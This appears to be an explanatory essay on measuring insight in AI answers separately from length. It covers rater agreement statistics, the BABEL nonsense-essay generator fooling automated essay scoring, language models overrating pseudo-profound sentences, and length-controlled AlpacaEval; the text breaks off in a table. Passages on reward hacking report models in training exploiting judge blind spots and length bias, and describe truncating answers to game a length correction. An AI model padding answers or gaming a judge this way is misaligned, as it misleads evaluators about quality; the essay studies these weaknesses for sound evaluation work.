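# Measuring Insight in AI Answers Separately from Length

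## What counts as substance, and how a measure of it is checked

Developers of AI systems score the systems' answers to compare models and often to train new ones, so traits that earn high scores tend to become more common. It is easy to score a program that runs or crashes, or a sum that is right or wrong, but harder to score an answer to an open question. Readers want such an answer to have substance, meaning a sound contribution to understanding the question, but an answer can seem to have substance merely because it is long or solemn. A measure of substance separate from length should rise when an answer explains more and stay the same when the answer only gets longer or grander.

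Take the question "Why can a hospital with better surgeons have a higher death rate?" A brief answer might run:

> Better surgeons get sicker patients because other doctors send them the cases nobody else will operate on. A surgeon's death rate therefore reflects how sick the patients were as well as how skilled the surgeon is.

A padded one:

> This is a fascinating question with many dimensions. Hospitals are complex institutions, and their death rates depend on a wide range of factors, including staffing, equipment, hygiene and funding. One factor worth considering is that surgeons who possess a high level of skill are frequently the ones who end up operating on those patients whose state of health is the most serious. Surgeons also differ in their training and experience. It is therefore important to look at the whole picture, since no single number can capture everything that happens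 in a hospital.

And one that sounds deep:

> Mastery and mortality are two faces of one threshold. Where healing rises highest, death, too, finds its fullest voice.

The brief answer contains an *insight*, a point that explains the question or changes how a reader understands it, beyond reporting facts about it. It also contains a small *synthesis*, a conclusion drawn from several considerations that none of them gives alone. Doctors pass hard cases to the best surgeons, and a death rate counts every patient alike, so the rate cannot rank surgeons by itself. A point has *non-obviousness* if a competent person in the field would not have produced it at once. A hospital statistician surely would have produced this one at once, so an answer can enlighten its reader and still be routine to an expert.

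*Padding* is text that an editor could delete without loss to the reader, and four of the five sentences in the padded answer are padding. The third sentence has a different fault, *verbosity*, which means using more words than the content needs. The reader would miss the point without it, but it takes 33 words to say what the brief answer says in five. A program that looks for deletable sentences would miss this fault.

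*Length* is only a count, and a long answer need not contain any padding. Suppose someone extended the brief answer with invented figures. Hospital A loses 1% of its routine patients and 10% of its hard cases, while Hospital B loses 2% and 20%. But A takes 900 hard cases and 100 routine ones, and B takes 100 hard cases and 900 routine ones, so A loses 91 patients in a thousand and B loses 38. These added sentences are useful because they let the reader check that a hospital can do better with both kinds of patient and still lose more patients overall. *Elaboration*, meaning detail added to an idea, sometimes helps in this way and sometimes adds nothing, as with details about staffing, equipment or hygiene.

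People disagree about whether a change in wording changes the substance. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three annotators whether small edits made a scientific sentence claim more than its evidence allowed. The researchers had lengthened 46 of the sentences without meaning to alter the claim. One annotator thought the claim had changed in 32 of them, while the other two thought it had changed in almost none. It still helps to distinguish density from verbosity. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) built a vocabulary for low-quality machine prose from the definitions of 19 experts. They classed *density*, the amount of substantive content relative to length, under usefulness, and verbosity under style.

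The deep-sounding answer is *pseudo-profound*, meaning that someone built it to seem deep but it has no determinate meaning. Readers can mistake it for a non-obvious point because both are surprising. One way to tell them apart is to ask what fact would make the sentence false. The brief answer would be false if better surgeons operated on healthier patients, but no fact would count against the deep-sounding answer. The deep-sounding answer is also the shortest of the three, at 19 words, so a scorer that ranked answers only by brevity would choose it.

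### Older definitions: creativity and patents

Psychologists who study creativity needed a definition that would exclude nonsense, however original. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, proposed three criteria: novelty (others write "originality"), utility and surprise. They follow the patent office's demand that an invention be new, useful and nonobvious. Each criterion takes a value from 0 to 1, and creativity is the product:

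C = N × U × S

Multiplying matters because a zero on any one score makes the total zero. Simonton's example is the "word salads" of some schizophrenic patients, which are novel and surprising but useless, so N = 1, U = 0 and S = 1. Their product is zero, as it would be for the mastery and mortality answer, although their average is two-thirds of full marks. A grading scheme that adds up points has the same problem as the average. Multiplying ordinary ratings does not quite fix this, since Simonton's formula needs scales with a true zero. On three scales from 1 to 5, a useless answer with top marks for novelty and surprise would still score 25 out of 125.

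The patent standard is more explicit about who must find an idea non-obvious. Under US law, an invention cannot be patented if, as a whole, it would have been obvious before the filing date to "a person having ordinary skill in the art". The USPTO's *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (2024) define this as a hypothetical person who knows the relevant field and has ordinary creativity. Before judging obviousness, an examiner must determine what earlier work contained, how the invention differs from it, and how skilled ordinary workers in the field are. A rater asked only "Is this point non-obvious?" has to guess at all of this.

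The guidelines are also relevant to synthesis. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the US Supreme Court reaffirmed that combining familiar elements by known methods is likely to be obvious if it yields only predictable results. It cited an earlier case in which two elements together did no more than they would have done one after the other. A literature summary that reports one finding and then another has much the same fault, because it draws no conclusion from the two together. But synthesis and non-obviousness are different, since the hospital answer combines its considerations properly and still reaches a result that an expert would predict.

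### Who gives the score, and in what form

Traditionally, *human raters* judge the substance of answers. A *rubric* breaks their judgement into weighted criteria, often written for one prompt. It might give three points for noticing that patients differ between hospitals and one for including an example. An *LLM judge* is a large language model told to score or compare answers, with or without a rubric. A *reward model* learns from the preferences of people or LLM judges to score any answer, and developers use those scores in training.

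*Absolute* (or pointwise) scoring gives each answer a number, while *pairwise* scoring picks the better of two answers. Pairwise scoring is usually more reliable, according to *SCAN* (2025), but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Absolute scoring needs fewer judgments but is often coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge scoring from 0 to 100 used only about 20 distinct values, and 67% of pairs tied. Comparing answers directly recovered some of the differences lost in the scores.

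Pairwise comparison can also produce differences where there are hardly any. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges scored two sets of responses on a ten-point scale. The averages differed by 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, neither distinguishable from chance. Yet when the same judges had to choose between responses, they kept picking winners, and often picked a different one when the comparison was repeated. Pairwise judgments are also more easily swayed by irrelevant features. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), irrelevant features that a judge favored flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences and 9% of absolute scores. This is a problem for measuring substance, because pairwise comparison detects finer differences than absolute scoring but is also more influenced by surface features.

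### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how closely repeated measurements, or different raters, agree. *Validity* is how well a score measures the quality it is named after. A thermometer stuck at one reading is perfectly reliable, as Chen and colleagues point out, but it is not valid because its reading doesn't change with the temperature.

An LLM judge can give consistent verdicts without measuring what it is meant to measure. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and ran many of them repeatedly on the same pairs of answers. The judge Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself. But when the researchers showed each pair in both orders, it favored one position, choosing the answer there about 69% of the time instead of half. Chen and colleagues found a subtler version of this problem in seven judges asked whether a claim overreached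 its evidence. The judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time when an edit changed only layout, register or word order, but they changed it only 31.9% of the time when an edit made the claim go further.

*Discriminant validity* means that a score for one quality does not merely repeat the score for another. Researchers test it by measuring several qualities with several methods and correlating all the scores in a table that psychologists call a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Two methods of scoring insight should agree closely with each other, but not with a word count. Scores for qualities with different names can still overlap. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) uses a framework with six dimensions, and only six of the 15 pairs of dimensions had correlations below 0.5.

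One reason for such overlap is *halo*, in which a rater's general impression affects every sub-score. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo as the correlation between sub-scores that real differences in ability do not explain. Having judges score each of five essay criteria in a separate call cut median halo from 0.31 to 0.16. Some overlap is presumably genuine, since a writer who has insights may well be good at synthesis too. A high correlation between the two scores is therefore a reason to look further but does not prove that the rater failed.

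### Reading an agreement statistic

The plainest statistic is the percentage of answers on which two raters agree. Its weakness is that raters who both say "no" nearly all the time will agree nearly all the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

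Suppose two raters read 100 answers and mark whether each makes a relevant point and whether it makes a non-obvious one. Half of the answers make a relevant point, and few make a non-obvious one. The raters disagree on ten answers for each question.

| Label | Both yes | One yes, one no | Both no | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant point | 45 | 10 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
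| Non-obvious point | 1 | 10 | 89 | 90% | 0.11 | 0.89 |

For the rare label, each rater says "yes" to six answers out of 100. Chance agreement is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8872, so with observed agreement of 0.90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or 0.11. If one rater gives every answer the same label, kappa is zero however often the other rater agrees. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), some sets of labels had a kappa of zero for this reason.

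*Gwet's AC1*, in the last column, has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "yes", so it never exceeds one half. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the general formula. For the rare label, the estimate is 0.1128 and AC1 is 0.89. In real data from Shaib and colleagues, who had three annotators mark problems of density, kappa was 0.17 and AC1 was 0.55.

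AC1 seems less useful for a quality like non-obviousness than statisticians often suggest when they treat the low kappa as a misleading "paradox" that AC1 repairs. The raters in the table flagged 11 answers between them and agreed on one. They agree well on which answers are ordinary, which raises AC1, but poorly on which are unusual, and anyone looking for insight wants to know about the unusual ones. It is safest to report the counts.

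Many papers call kappas of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Landis and Koch, who proposed these bands, admitted that they were arbitrary, and the bands do not carry over to AC1. Percentage agreement also needs careful interpretation. Norman and colleagues observe that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human verdicts, has a kappa of about 0.48. With three possible verdicts and chance agreement of one-third, correcting for chance would lower 85% only to 0.775. Their percentage leaves out the cases that humans called ties, which probably explains much of the difference between 0.775 and 0.48.

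*Krippendorff's alpha* is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It handles any number of raters, missing ratings, and scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones. The *intraclass correlation* suits numerical scores and measures the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, notes that values above 0.75 conventionally count as strong, and that the figure for one rater differs from the figure for an average of several. The intraclass correlation also depends on which answers people score. If real differences contribute four units of variance and rater error contributes one, the result is 0.8. If the same raters score a more uniform batch, with one unit of real variance and the same rater error, it drops to 0.5. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM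 Judges* (2026) warns against reading such a coefficient as a property of the judge alone.

A *rank correlation*, such as Spearman's, measures only how closely two raters agree on the order of the answers. Like ordinary correlations, it ignores how harshly each rater marks. The 12 judges in Sunkavalli's study looked interchangeable because they all correlated with human essay scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, yet their average marks lay up to 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. Comparing alpha with a rank correlation can show what kind of disagreement judges have. A low alpha with a high rank correlation would suggest that they order the answers similarly but use the scale differently. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, the two figures were nearly identical, so the judges did disagree about which answers were better.

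### Why agreement is not enough

If two hurried raters both prefer whichever answer looks like more work, they will both pick the padded hospital answer, and they will keep agreeing throughout the experiment. No statistic computed from their votes can reveal the mistake, because both raters make it. James adds that biased or oversimplified guidelines can also lead careful raters to agree on the wrong answer, and that low agreement sometimes reflects real ambiguity in the material. Asking one judge many times does not help either. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated calls made scores steadier but did not make them accurate.

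Agreement with human votes is better evidence, but a judge could match many of those votes without assessing substance. Chen and colleagues built predictors that used only the surface form of a pair of answers. The predictors reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench.

Such a score may still be useful as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the quality one cares about. When people write answers normally, length might be a tolerable proxy for effort, and effort for substance. But a proxy can become unreliable when someone optimizes for it. For example, a hospital's death rate is a proxy for the quality of its surgery. A hospital that loses money for every death can either operate better or turn away the sickest patients. Turning them away is easier, and once hospitals do it, a low death rate no longer indicates good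 surgery.

Training puts the same pressure on a model. If a judge gives one point for a sound idea and one point for every extra 200 words, and words are easier to produce than ideas, training will favour words. *Reward hacking* means raising the score used in training while moving away from the quality it was meant to represent. Correcting scores for length prevents one form of reward hacking, but training on rubrics allows others wherever the criteria are loose. Chen and colleagues warn that a model in training may exploit any differences the judge cannot detect. High agreement between raters gives little protection. In *PReMISE* (2026), refining a set of rubrics cut a measure of how often answers fooled the judge from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519.

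## Meaningless text that scores well: essay machines and pseudo-profound sentences

A researcher can test a scorer by giving it text with no substance, even without an exact definition of substance. Any credit the text earns must come from something else, such as its length, vocabulary or tone. Critics of automatic essay marking have run this test on programs that grade exams. Psychologists have run it on people, using sentences such as "Consciousness is the growth of coherence, and of us", and other researchers have since given the same sentences to language models.

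### Trins and proxes

Ellis Page of the University of Connecticut began working on grading school essays by computer in December 1964. Computers of the time could not tell whether a student had chosen an apt word, but they could count the words that were not on a list of common ones, and students with better diction probably use more of these less common words. In 1966 Page called the quality that a judge cares about a *trin*, from "intrinsic", and the countable approximation, now called a proxy, a *prox*.

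Page describes the method in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*. At least four teachers marked each of 272 high-school essays, clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program computed 30 "proxes", measurable features such as length and the number of commas. A regression then found the weights that best reproduced the teachers' marks. The length of an essay correlated with its mark at 0.32, so length alone accounted for about a tenth of the variation. The correlation was 0.34 for the number of commas, 0.51 for average word length, and 0.71 for all 30 proxes together. Page also computed weights from one set of 138 essays and used them to grade 138 essays by other students. A table headed "Which One is the Computer?" gives the correlations between the marks of each pair of judges, counting the computer as one of five. They ranged from 0.44 to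 0.61.

In 1966, eight English teachers from a pool of 32 rated each of 256 essays for ideas, organization, style, mechanics and creativity. The study responded to skeptics who had told Page that a machine might grade mechanics but never originality. The same 30 counts predicted the creativity ratings (0.71) about as well as the ratings for style (0.73) and mechanics (0.69). The teachers agreed less about creativity than about any other trait, and once Page corrected for this, creativity and ideas were the two traits that the computer predicted best.

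Page took this as a success, but the program largely ignored word order, so it could hardly have told an original argument from the same words scrambled. The correlation may have arisen because creative students also use longer and more varied words, or because the teachers were partly marking the words when they thought they were marking creativity. Separating these explanations requires a text that has the proxes without the trin.

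Later programs used more refined proxes. E-rater, the Educational Testing Service's (ETS) program, combines about a dozen in a linear regression. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) lists counts of errors, sentence variety, vocabulary, organization and development among them. Critics say that e-rater computed the last two, which sound like judgments of substance, from the number and length of an essay's paragraphs. Length was a reasonable prox for ordinary essays. Education Week (1995), reporting on Page's later work, gave it as an example of a prox because human raters tend to give longer essays higher scores. Cahill and colleagues, two of whom worked at ETS, add that people who write well under time pressure naturally write more.

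### Nonsense with the right proxes

In 2014 Les Perelman, who had directed writing programs at MIT, and three undergraduates built the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator (BABEL), a program meant to supply only the proxies. It takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical-looking sentences full of long, rare words, such as "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?" The team worked largely from published descriptions of e-rater. They met once a week and finished in four weeks, Perelman (2020) recalls in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*.

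Perelman then paid to submit essays to a practice site for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admissions test for graduate schools, where e-rater marked them from 1 to 6. Perelman lists the results for 38 essays in *BABEL Generator*. Sixteen received a 6, eighteen a 5 and four a 4. The site's automatic comments included praise for "a clear and insightful position on the issue".

The scores rose with length:

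| Length in words | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 481–536 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 558–858 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 896–998 | 0 | 12 | 16 |

With ordinary essays, it is hard to tell whether length raises scores or good writers write more. These essays were all equally empty, so the writer's ability cannot explain why longer ones scored higher. Going from about 500 words to nearly 1,000 raised the score by a point and a half. Perelman made the longer essays by generating two texts from the same keywords and interleaving their paragraphs. This added no ideas, but the higher e-rater scores may reflect the extra paragraphs as well as the extra words. Scores stopped rising with length only at the site's limit, where an essay of 1,071 words received a zero for being too long.

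A BABEL essay would not have done so well in the real exam, because a trained person also marks each GRE essay. If that mark is far from e-rater's, a second person marks the essay and ETS uses the two human marks. The experiment is therefore better evidence about e-rater's scores than about final GRE scores.

### The testing company's detector

Bejar and colleagues at ETS had already studied a trick of this kind in 2014. They replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same score. Perelman objected that 5% was a small change, ten words in a 200-word essay.

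Cahill and colleagues tested BABEL itself on a much larger scale, generating 106,239 essays for 100 exam questions. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5 without raising any of its warnings for unusual essays. A 2016 version with a new coherence feature lowered many of the scores to 3, but it didn't change the scores on a task that asks students to compare two sources. Cahill and colleagues conceded that the scores were still much higher than the essays deserved.

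They then trained a classifier to tell BABEL essays from students' essays with similar e-rater scores. It made no mistakes on 41,260 test essays. It flagged only 90 of 434,656 essays from real exams, and human raters had judged 89 of those unscorable or given them the lowest mark.

The classifier used the same features that had earned the essays their high marks. BABEL's words were so rare that its essays' values on the vocabulary feature did not overlap with those of the students' essays. A linear regression keeps raising the score as a feature rises, even far beyond the range of real essays, whereas a classifier can treat an extreme value as a sign that an essay was generated. Cahill and colleagues observe that a BABEL sentence like "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" makes no more sense with "rowdy" and "greed" in place of the rarer words. A generator that made such substitutions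 throughout might escape a detector that depends on vocabulary.

They also tried a more general measure, the average similarity in meaning between all pairs of content words in an essay. Students' essays were more cohesive than BABEL's on every task, though the scores overlapped considerably on the task with two sources. But the words in an essay can be related even when its sentences mean nothing. The deep-sounding hospital answer would presumably score well, because mastery, mortality, healing and death are related words.

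Perelman called the detector a solution in search of a problem, since no student can run BABEL in an exam room. But students can memorize long words and pad their paragraphs. ETS researchers reported in 2012 that e-rater scored test takers from mainland China more than half a point higher than human raters did on one GRE essay. One explanation they considered was that coaching schools had students memorize large chunks of well-formed text. If so, students were already earning marks by optimizing for the proxies e-rater measures.

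### Neural essay scorers

Neural networks learn their own features from marked essays, but some still give high scores to meaningless text. Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, gave BABEL essays to five scorers, four of them neural, on eight school essay questions. The scorer that used BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, gave the highest scores overall, with averages between 87% and 97% of the way up the scale, depending on the question. A memory network, which compares each essay with stored examples, gave between 60% and 100%. The other two networks gave much lower scores. One of them, SkipFlow, was designed to capture coherence but still gave between 20% and 40%.

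Other experiments make it doubtful that SkipFlow detected the nonsense. In *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) shuffled the sentences of students' essays. The scores changed by 10% for SkipFlow, 3% for a BERT scorer and 2% for the memory network, and nearly half of the scores that changed went up. Shuffling individual words had similarly small effects. Using a method that divides an essay's score among its words, they also found that SkipFlow gave almost no weight to anything after the first 30% of an essay. A scorer like this may mark nonsense down because of the particular words it contains, so nonsense made of other words may score well. An earlier version of the work, *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (Parekh, Singla and colleagues, 2020), reported a BABEL essay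 that SkipFlow scored at 22 out of 30, while the average for the same question in Kabra and colleagues' test was 12.

Singla and colleagues found that rare words such as "legerdemain" and "propinquity" lowered scores, while more familiar ones such as "celebration" and "demonstration" raised them, contrary to what Perelman's account would predict. Perelman was describing e-rater, which rewards rare words by design, so both findings can be right. Each scorer has its own weaknesses, and some are much easier to exploit than those BABEL targets. Adding the words "loyalty gratitude friendship" to essays on one question raised SkipFlow's scores by half the scale on average.

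Singla and colleagues also proposed a detector that used GPT-2, an early language model, to measure how predictable an essay's wording was, and flagged essays that were unusually unpredictable. On one question, it caught every BABEL essay and passed 99% of normal ones. It works because BABEL's sentences are strange as well as empty, so it offers little protection against fluent platitudes, which are empty but highly predictable.

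### Pseudo-profound sentences

Unlike BABEL essays, some shorter nonsense fools people who read it. Pennycook and colleagues (2015) studied such sentences and called them "pseudo-profound bullshit". Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023) assembled 30 of them for *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*. Twenty came from two websites that insert impressive words at random into grammatical sentences. The other ten were vague tweets by Deepak Chopra, who writes about spirituality. For comparison, they included ten mundane sentences, such as "Newborn babies require constant attention", and ten motivational ones, such as "Your teacher can open the door, but you must enter by yourself."

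The 198 participants rated how profound each sentence was, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very"). They rated the mundane sentences lowest and the motivational ones highest. The pseudo-profound sentences averaged 2.56, between "somewhat" (2) and "fairly" (3) profound. People with higher verbal intelligence, and those more inclined to deliberate, were less likely to find the pseudo-profound sentences profound.

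It is debatable whether a rating of 2.56 shows that people detected the nonsense. Herrera-Berg and colleagues treat any rating below the midpoint of 3 as "not profound". But four of the scale's five labels describe a sentence as at least somewhat profound, and 2.56 falls between "somewhat" and "fairly". Someone who fully recognized that a sentence was meaningless would answer 1. The instructions may also have raised the ratings, because participants were told that the study was about how people experience the profound and were asked to think about what each sentence might mean, which encourages a charitable reading.

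Some of the sentences may also have had meaning. A person wrote the ten tweets and may have meant something by them. Random methods can produce sense by accident. Herrera-Berg and colleagues made 30 further sentences by swapping nouns in the original ones, and the example they print is "Forgiveness means letting go of the hope for a better past." That remark is intelligible and arguably good, so a rater who called it profound would not be making a mistake.

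### Language models as raters of profundity

Herrera-Berg and colleagues gave the same sentences and scale to GPT-4 and five smaller models. They report an average rating of 3.70 for the pseudo-profound sentences, compared with 2.56 from people. The 3.70 figure seems to be for GPT-4 alone, since the main text gives detailed statistics only for that model.

GPT-4 rated all three types of sentence (pseudo-profound, mundane and motivational) higher than people did, and the size of the gap did not differ significantly between them. Much of the 3.70 may therefore reflect a lenient use of the scale. Flan-T5 and Vicuna, two of the smaller models, overrated only the pseudo-profound sentences, which is better evidence that the style itself raised the ratings.

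Sentences that GPT-4 rated higher also tended to get higher ratings from people, even allowing for the type of sentence, but a rating one point higher from GPT-4 went with a human rating only 0.15 points higher. A study that reported only a correlation with human ratings could have made GPT-4 look like a passable judge of profundity, even though it rated random sentences as more than "fairly" profound.

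The researchers also tested two versions of the instructions that showed the models one or three pseudo-profound sentences and explained that these were not profound because the combination of words had no meaning. This lowered GPT-4's ratings of the nonsense to a level not significantly different from people's and left its ratings of the other sentences unchanged. GPT-4 could apparently identify the nonsense once warned to expect some. The other models did not detect it even with the same instructions.

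Seven other versions used chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to work through a problem in steps before answering. They did not help, but this was hardly a fair test, because the models could produce only a single token, the rating, and so could not write out any steps. Many language models now reason at length before they answer, so the 3.70 from 2023 is not a good guide to how they would rate the same sentences.

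Meta released Llama-2 both with and without reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. The version with this training rated every type of sentence as more profound. Herrera-Berg and colleagues suggest that the training may make models too credulous, which would fit later evidence that reward models favor vague answers. But this is only one pair of models, and a model that was more lenient in general would produce the same result.

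### What a contentless control can establish

Researchers call tests like these *controls* because the right answer is known in advance. A contentless control measures false positives, which here means credit that a scorer gives to text that doesn't deserve it. If e-rater gives nonsense a 5, then a 5 from e-rater is not evidence that an essay makes sense, even if its marks closely match teachers' marks on ordinary essays. The control also shows a scale's effective minimum. A judge that rates nonsense at 3.70 out of 5 has only 1.30 points left to separate routine answers from brilliant ones.

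Passing the control proves much less, because a scorer that gave every text the lowest mark would also pass. Tk-Instruct, another model that Herrera-Berg and colleagues tested, tended toward low scores. It was the only one that did not overrate the nonsense, but it also underrated the motivational sentences. Essay programs can also undervalue good writing. Perelman reports that Mark Shermis, a strong advocate of automatic scoring, ran the 271-word Gettysburg Address through several early programs, which gave it only 2s and 3s. The speech does not answer an exam question, so the marks were not exactly wrong, but they are not evidence that the programs recognized substance.

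To test for that, researchers also need answers known to contain an insight, matched with the nonsense for length and style. Even then, a scorer might succeed merely by telling sense from nonsense. The test should therefore also include answers that are true, relevant and obvious, which the scorer should rank below the insightful ones. The mundane sentences in Pennycook and colleagues' study come close to this, but their tone is so plain that a rater could give them low scores without considering what they say.

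Nonsense is also an extreme case. A judge that rejects every BABEL essay might still prefer the padded hospital answer, which makes sense throughout, to the brief one. Cahill and colleagues expect essays that mix some nonsense with reasonable text to be harder to catch than pure BABEL. A control also loses its value once developers train a scorer to recognize that kind of nonsense, as ETS did. Later tests need nonsense from a different source, such as BABEL sentences rewritten in common words, or fluent paragraphs that stay on the topic and never make a point.

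## Removing the effect of length from preference scores

Perelman could isolate the effect of length on e-rater because the BABEL essays were all equally meaningless. Ordinary answers differ in content as well as length, so researchers have to estimate how much length contributes to a score. The usual method is to collect many comparisons between answers, measure how strongly extra length is associated with winning, and subtract that contribution. AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, two well-known rankings of language models, adopted it in 2024.

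### How a model can win by writing more

A *win rate* is the share of comparisons that a model wins. AlpacaEval gives 805 instructions to the model under test and to a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. An LLM judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, assigns each pair of answers a probability that the tested model's answer is better. AlpacaEval's win rate is the average of these probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three instructions would give a win rate of 60%. A model compared with itself scores 50%.

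AlpacaEval randomized the order of the answers but did not correct for length, because people in its data had a similar preference for long answers. This became a problem once developers were competing for places on a leaderboard. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a developer could easily raise a model's score by changing only the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when asked for as much detail as possible, but 22.9% when asked to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information. Asking for detail also raised Claude 2.1's score from 15.7% to 24.4%, above the 18.3% that Mixtral scored with ordinary answers.

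### The regression behind the corrected win rate

Dubois and colleagues asked what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. Such a regression works in *log odds*, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Log odds of 0 mean an even chance, 1 means about 73%, and −1 means about 27%. For each instruction, the log odds that model *m* beats baseline *b* are the sum of three terms:

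log odds = (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ

The first term is the model's general advantage over the baseline. In the second, *d* is the difference in length between the two answers, *s* is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is how strongly length is associated with winning for this model. The tanh function flattens out, reaching 0.76 at one standard deviation and 0.96 at two, so each further increase in the length difference counts for less. The third term adjusts for the instruction, with γₓ representing how hard instruction *x* is for the baseline, which might, for example, be much better at code than at anything else.

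The researchers estimated the γ values once, using all the models, and the other coefficients separately for each model, so that adding a new model would not change older scores. To correct a win rate, they set the length term to zero for every instruction, converted the log odds back into probabilities and averaged them.

Suppose a model has a general disadvantage of −0.4 and a φ of 1. Its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's on an essay question and half a standard deviation longer on a coding question.

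| | Model | Length | Instruction | Chance of winning | Chance without length term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay question | −0.4 | +0.76 | +0.3 | 66% | 48% |
| Coding question | −0.4 | +0.46 | −0.3 | 44% | 33% |
| Average | | | | 55% | 40% |

The model seemed slightly better than the baseline, and after the correction it is clearly worse.

The method works only if the difference in length between a model's answers and the baseline's varies. If the model's answers were always longer by the same amount, the length term would be constant, and the regression could not separate the effect of length from the model's general advantage.

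### What the correction changed

The corrected scores depended much less on what Dubois and colleagues told the models about length. Each cell gives the raw win rate, then the corrected one:

| Model | Told to be concise | No instruction about length | Told to be detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
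| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |

The regression shrank GPT-4 Turbo's range of scores from 41 points to 10. The remaining gap may be length bias that the regression missed, or the concise answers may have left out something useful. On the leaderboard, a 2023 version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places, while a version of Mistral whose answers were more than twice as long fell eight. Open models that had been through preference training lost the most, and Dubois and colleagues thought this was consistent with those models having exploited the length bias.

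They also compared AlpacaEval's ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote. After the length correction, the rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The Arena's votes had not been corrected for length at the time, so the higher correlation means the new ranking was closer to people's preferences, including any preference for long answers. It does not show that removing all of the length effect was better than removing half.

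The correction also gave developers a new way to inflate their scores. A developer could cut every answer to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression would then attribute the model's losses to short answers and predict that it would nearly always win at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They added a penalty on large values of φ, which reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

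### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, proposed that the quality a judge perceives is the sum of two parts, *desirability* and *information mass*, and doubted that judges care about length itself. Desirability covers traits such as correctness, consistency and freedom from abuse, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in an answer, and longer answers usually have more. They measured it by *conditional entropy*, roughly how unpredictable the answer remains once the instruction is known.

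To test this, the researchers had GPT-4 compare altered answers with ordinary ones. Answers pasted three times, which were longer but contained no new information, won less than half the time. So did answers full of broad, unrelated details and matched to the ordinary answers for entropy. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

The pasting experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 did not simply reward length, but few real answers are padded so crudely. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 preferred a long, redundant answer about whether a tweet was offensive, while people preferred a shorter one. The comparison of detailed and concise answers is weaker evidence, because length and information rose together and either could have caused the wins. Entropy is also a poor measure of substance, since a list of random telephone numbers is very hard to predict but explains nothing.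 Any measure of density built on entropy has the same problem.

Their remedy, *AdapAlpaca*, compares answers of similar length, so no later correction is needed. GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to each AlpacaEval instruction, one of up to 200 words, one of 200 to 400, and so on up to 1,000. The judge compares a model's answer with the reference in the same length range.

Hu and colleagues then asked people to judge three sets of GPT-4's answers: concise ones, detailed ones, and "enhanced" ones, which GPT-4 was prompted to make detailed, relevant and logical. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each set won.

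| Answers | People, usual reference | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | People, matched reference | AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
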